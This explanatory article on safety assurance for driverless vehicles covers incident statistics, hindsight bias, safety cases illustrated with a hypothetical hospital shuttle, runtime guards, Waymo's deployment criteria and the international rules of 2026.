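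Citations are a poor substitute for that count. The first violation that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September, led to no citation. Buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing cars, but a district without them would document far fewer violations even if the cars behaved the same way. The figures depend partly on how carefully people look for problems, as they do with recalls of medical devices.

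The uncertainty is even greater when there is only one event. Cruise's cars dragged one pedestrian in about five million miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million. Investigators chose that crash because it was severe, so it can't be treated as a random sample of how Cruise's cars drove.

### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known 19th-century war and asking how probable various outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more probable than the others did, even when asked to ignore what they had been told.

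Accident reports can lead to the same mistake. An investigator will find it alarming that Uber's software reset its tracking each time it relabeled an object, but before the crash this was one of thousands of design choices, and engineers were probably worried about many others that have never hurt anybody. Investigations also focus on the times a rule did harm. The one-second delay in Uber's software may have prevented some rear-end crashes, and Cruise's instruction to pull over may have cleared many lanes safely. A company that deletes a rule after one accident without checking what else it did could make its cars more dangerous.

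One way to limit hindsight bias is to judge designers only by what they could have known at the time. Uber has little excuse by that standard, because about three-quarters of the pedestrians killed on American roads die away from junctions, and those figures were public long before 2018. Any list of scenarios based on them would have started with people crossing mid-block. The San Francisco crash was much harder to predict, since another car had to throw a pedestrian into the Cruise car's path. But designers could have asked what the car should do if somebody might be underneath it without foreseeing that sequence.

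Waymo's first violation may also have been hard to foresee, because it came from an interaction between two parts of the software that each had a sensible purpose. That defence no longer held after October 2025, when the company's own engineers identified the fault. From then on, evidence of school bus violations came in at a rate of more than one a week, and Waymo had to decide what to do while it waited to learn whether the update had worked.

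## Safety cases: combining evidence into a decision to deploy

The decision to let a driverless vehicle carry passengers might draw on a proof about some of the code, thousands of simulated runs, a few million miles on the road and an accident report. These can't simply be added together. In many industries, engineers combine such findings in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

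A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the brakes stop the vehicle within six metres". Evidence can be measurements, tests, proofs or records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports a claim, and why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

### A shuttle between a station and a hospital

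Suppose a town wants to run four driverless shuttles on a fixed route between its railway station and its hospital. The shuttles share the road with pedestrians, drive at up to 20 kilometres an hour and stay in the depot when it snows. A neural network drives them using cameras. A separate laser scanner, running a few lines of ordinary code, acts as a runtime guard that can apply the brakes.

The top claim is that a shuttle will drive into a person no more than once in a million hours of service. The four shuttles together run 16,800 hours a year, so this limit works out to about one such collision every 60 years.

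| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The town knows the hazards on the route | A survey, a month of recorded traffic, interviews with bus drivers and hospital porters |
| The network puts a shuttle on course to hit someone at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours with a safety driver aboard and no such error |
| When that happens, the guard fails to stop the shuttle at most once in 1,000 times | 3,000 track tests with dummies and no failure, and a proof that the code brakes whenever the scanner reports an object ahead |
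| The shuttles never exceed 20 kilometres an hour or run in snow | A proof about the speed limiter, and the depot's written procedure |
| All of this stays true in service | Brake inspections, a review of every software update, and monitoring |

Multiplying one error in 1,000 hours by one guard failure in 1,000 errors gives one collision in a million hours. Each rate is a 95% confidence limit, so the town can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The shuttles can complete the 3,000 hours in about nine weeks, but testing the top claim directly would take them nearly 180 years.

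Then a porter mentions that the hospital laundry vents steam across the road on cold mornings. The cameras can't see through it. The scanner detects it, and the shuttles kept braking for it early on, so the engineers set the guard to ignore faint reflections. A person standing in the steam may also produce only a faint reflection, in which case the guard would ignore them.

Safety engineers call a doubt like this a *defeater*. It undermines the step from the track tests to the claim about the guard, without contradicting the test results. The tests took place in clear air, so they were not a fair sample of the situations in which the network makes mistakes. If a tenth of the network's dangerous errors happen in steam, and the guard misses half the people there, the guard fails in about 5% of dangerous errors instead of 0.1%. A shuttle would then hit somebody about once every 14 months. The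 engineers could add a radar and repeat the tests in steam, but moving the vent may be cheapest.

The survey of hazards may well be the most important item in the table, although it looks the least technical. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify software against its safety requirements. They attribute all the software-related accidents to faults in the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not accounted for the failure of a single sensor.

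### Trusting the learned part as little as possible

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify very high confidence. Aircraft engineers also rely on their understanding of the design. They know what each part should do and why it does so, which lets them argue that few or no faults remain, but nobody has that kind of understanding of a trained network.

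Bloomfield and Rushby propose designing the system so that its safety depends on the AI model as little as possible, which they call the *dependability* perspective. The alternative, the *trustworthiness* perspective, is to train, adjust and test the model until it deserves trust itself. They welcome such work but don't think it amounts to assurance, which requires a justified limit on how often the system fails. They found that the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments mostly consider only trustworthiness, and that the proposed remedy is usually to adjust the same model. They object that this makes the model the safeguard against its own failures.

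How much this matters depends on the required failure rate. They describe a limit of one failure in 1,000 as weak assurance, one in a million as modest and one in a billion as strong. The shuttle needs only modest assurance, which is partly why nine weeks of driving can contribute so much to its safety case.

### How a guard works, and how it fails

Several times a second, the shuttle's guard reads the scanner, calculates the ground the shuttle would cover before stopping, and checks whether anything is there. At 20 kilometres an hour, the shuttle needs about 5.5 metres to stop, assuming a 0.3-second reaction time and firm braking. If an object is within that distance plus a margin, the guard brakes regardless of the network's command. Engineers can read all of the guard's code and prove properties of it.

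A guard also adds hazards. A sudden stop can throw a standing passenger to the floor, and an operator tired of false alarms may weaken the guard, as the shuttle's engineers did when steam caused them. The rest of the vehicle also has to take the guard into account, because a simple guard may classify a safe manoeuvre as dangerous, and the network then has to choose a different one.

The benefit of a guard depends on a conditional probability:

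chance of a collision = chance that the network errs × chance that the guard fails when the network errs.

If the network and the guard each fail once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But if one in a hundred of the network's errors happens in a situation that also defeats the guard, they fail together about once in a million demands, a hundred times as often. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no feasible test can verify independence at such low rates, as with separately written programs that vote. Testing can support the weaker claim that the guard catches most errors.

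Guards are easiest to justify when they don't need AI. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and steer it back. The drone then stays safe even if the network flies it badly within that block. But a car's guard has to locate other people, which usually takes a neural network. If the guard uses the main system's list of nearby objects, it will miss any pedestrian the main system left off the list.

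A guard without AI can detect that something is in the way, but usually not what it is. The slow shuttle can safely stop for a cardboard box as well as for a child, but a car that brakes hard for a box on a motorway may cause a pile-up. Simple guards also miss many dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association, in which automatic emergency braking prevented some rear-end crashes but gave no protection when cars met side-on at a junction.

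They therefore propose several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift too far, and a shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, a second AI with its own sensors could treat every object as an obstacle and give it plenty of room, with a simple emergency brake behind it. The second AI might change lanes early to avoid the box, for example. The safety case couldn't rely on it much, because it is also a learned system, but it would make a crude brake tolerable because the brake would rarely have to act.

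The emergency brake still can't prevent every kind of crash, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge being torn between guards they can assure and guards that drive acceptably. Their cleanest solution is to give the vehicle a simpler task. For example, a shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. This wouldn't work for most taxi trips, which go to places without such a track.

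### Waymo's case from performance

The opposing view is that good performance across enough varied conditions can justify trust in a vehicle, even if nobody understands its neural networks. Philosophers would call this reliabilism. Waymo's approach is the best-documented example, although the company also analyses hazards and checks requirements, and says that no single method is enough.

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case but not the safety case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company structures its claims, and describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software, enters a new city or introduces a new vehicle.

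Six of the twelve criteria concern only how the car drives. One compares the car with a model of an attentive driver in staged conflicts. Another compares its predicted crash rate per million miles, based on simulations and earlier driving, with a human benchmark. The other four cover stopping where it shouldn't, compliance with traffic law, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries. The remaining six criteria include cybersecurity, unresolved software faults and monitoring on the road.

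The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board then decides. Targets are set before each review so that nobody can lower them after seeing the results. No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say it isn't currently possible to add up every source of risk in one number, so the overall decision is a judgement. Their paper omits the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the criteria are.

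The board can approve deployment with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, limiting the fleet's total mileage, allowing more driving in one city than in another, and introducing the software to a few cars at a time. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company then checks its predictions against what happens on the road.

Whether this is enough depends largely on how safe the car has to be. If it has to injure fewer people than human drivers do, Waymo's record is strong evidence that its past releases met that standard. But Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said even 320 deaths a year in Germany from driverless cars, a tenth of the current road toll, would be a disaster. Such expectations would bring the target close to aviation's,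 which is one failure in a billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, showing this from driving alone would take about 90 billion miles without a failure, over 300 times the distance Waymo has driven.

The record also can't show that the next release is as good as the last. In August 2025, Waymo released software that led its cars to pass stopped school buses, a few months after it had published its criteria. One criterion measures whether cars obey traffic law, and another measures whether they hold up other vehicles. The fault arose where those two aims conflicted, and a simple guard could have covered that case.

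### Learning from the first passengers

Installing a new release in only a few cars limits the harm if it is worse than the old one. If Waymo installed it in 5% of its fleet for two weeks, those cars would drive about 400,000 miles at early 2026 mileage and have 0.27 injury crashes on average. If the new release doubled the crash rate, the average would rise to 0.54, so the company would probably see no injury crash in either case.

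Injuries are too rare to monitor at this stage, so companies also need to count more frequent events. The standard UL 4600 relies heavily on *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, a safety case might claim that the car normally stays at least a metre from pedestrians. If the old release came closer than that once every 1,000 miles, the company would expect about 400 violations over those two weeks from a new release that was no worse. A count of 480 would be very unlikely by chance. But an indicator can detect only the problems it measures, and this one would not have revealed the school-bus fault.

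Monitoring also gives engineers a chance to repair faults before they cause a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and fixing faults greatly improves safety in the long run. Under plausible assumptions, this holds even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect.

The obvious objection is that the public bears the risk of the experiment. Pedestrians can't avoid encountering driverless taxis the way passengers can avoid riding in them. Patients in a clinical trial give their consent, and an independent committee can often stop the trial early. Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car, had not agreed to take part in the test. The people who benefit from Bishop's long-run improvement also may not be the ones who were exposed to the early risk.

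Koopman objects to expanding a fleet in stages justified only by tests and accumulating miles. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts the practice if engineers have good prior reasons to expect few faults, but points out that early users still face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the beginning and further experience only reduces it. That seems right, but the condition is demanding. It rules out using the public to discover whether the risk is tolerable, and it is hardest to meet for a learned system, because the design gives assessors little reason to be confident beforehand.

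The condition is easier to meet when deployment starts where the alternative is worse. At a panel reported by Aerospace America, Natasha Neogi of NASA gave the example of firefighting drones, which keep human firefighters out of danger while developers collect data. Regulators can also control the stages of deployment. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then had to ask a second agency, the state's Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

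### What the rules accept in late 2026

Road regulators have largely chosen safety cases over fixed tests, while aviation authorities are trying to fit machine learning into their existing system.

| Rule or guidance | What a developer has to show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (road vehicles and other autonomous products) | A safety case covering a long list of topics, with indicators that test its claims in use | Voluntary standard; third edition published in 2023 |
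| UN Regulation No. 185 (driverless vehicles) | A safety case, audited safety management, credible tests and monitoring in use | Adopted in June 2026; expected to take effect in January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (driverless vehicles) | Much the same, applied through each country's own system | Established in June 2026; needs national laws to give it effect |
| European aviation guidance | Sound training data and a controlled training process, plus the usual aircraft safety assessment | Guidance issued in 2024; formal proposal published for comment in November 2025 |
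| US aviation roadmap | Compliance with existing aircraft rules, with AI introduced gradually | Published in 2024; a plan, not a rule |

The UN rules are the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. A manufacturer must show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It must also show that its simulations and other tests are credible, record safety data in the vehicle, and report how the vehicle performs in service. Japan's representative said at a drafting session that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

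The rules exist in two versions because countries approve cars differently. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act later if it finds a defect. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists a regulation for the first system and a separate global technical regulation that can serve the second. NHTSA had asked for public comments on the draft, partly to decide how it might relate to future American rules (NHTSA, 2026).

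Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to do so about a month after the vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the regulation for type approval better, because its underlying treaty gives governments six months to object. Even then, the regulation will apply only in countries that have neither objected nor opted out, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

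Neither UL 4600 nor the UN rules set a single maximum crash rate. This lets assessors consider many kinds of evidence, but two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case. In 2026, UN delegates were still drafting guidance to reduce such differences, with a revised version due in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China told the drafting group that its own regulation would add more detailed requirements. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

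Aviation is stricter about change. Developers freeze a network before it flies, so it can't keep learning in flight, and run it on hardware that always gives the same output for the same input. Zoldi's *AI, Data and Discipline* describes the additional evidence, which engineers call *learning assurance*. Developers have to show that the data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, keep test data strictly separate from training data, and trace both back to the requirements. They also include unusable or irrelevant images, labeled as such, so that the network learns what lies outside its task.

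The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance follows this approach for AI that assists or works alongside people, but does not cover AI that acts without human oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves software only as part of a particular aircraft, engine or propeller, so a network that works well in one aeroplane doesn't automatically qualify for another. This avoids some of the problems of frequent updates, but doesn't explain how to show that a network is good enough for a critical task. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies the validation of autonomous systems at Stanford University, told the same panel as Neogi that there are "no well-established methodologies to validate artificial intelligence".

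### Looking for reasons to say no

A company usually writes its safety case when it already wants to launch, so its staff may look mainly for evidence that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the concern and hope that publishing Waymo's method will help counter it.

Engineers completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in 2005. The next year, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so had looked less carefully for faults. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

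One remedy is to have people other than the engineers write the safety case. Waymo assigned the writing to safety specialists who had not developed the methods they were describing. The engineers then corrected mistakes, and another independent reviewer looked for bias. This should help, but all of the reviewers worked at Waymo, which wants to expand.

Outside auditors have less reason to favour a launch, although the company usually pays them. According to Waymo (2025), the German testing firm TÜV SÜD examined the company's documents, interviewed its staff and found that the company manages its safety case in line with industry standards. That finding is about the process, and a company can follow a good process and still reach the wrong conclusion. TÜV SÜD also approved Waymo's remote assistance programme. Two months after Waymo announced the approval, a remote worker wrongly told a car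 in Austin that the school bus in front of it had no active signals.

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to deliberately argue against the safety case. In their method, Assurance 2.0, assessors search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), record each one, and either answer it or change the system. They should accept the top claim only when they can't find a credible doubt that would overturn it. This search should find problems like the steam outside the hospital, but only if somebody asks the porter. A regulator could test its assessors by planting a few known flaws in a safety case and counting how many they find.

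A company can also commit in advance to which results would count against its claims. The shuttle's safety case allows one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, or about 1.4 a month across the four shuttles. If that claim is true, there is less than a 2% chance that the guard will have to rescue five or more people from such errors in a given month. The town could agree before opening day to suspend the service after five rescues in a month until engineers have explained them.
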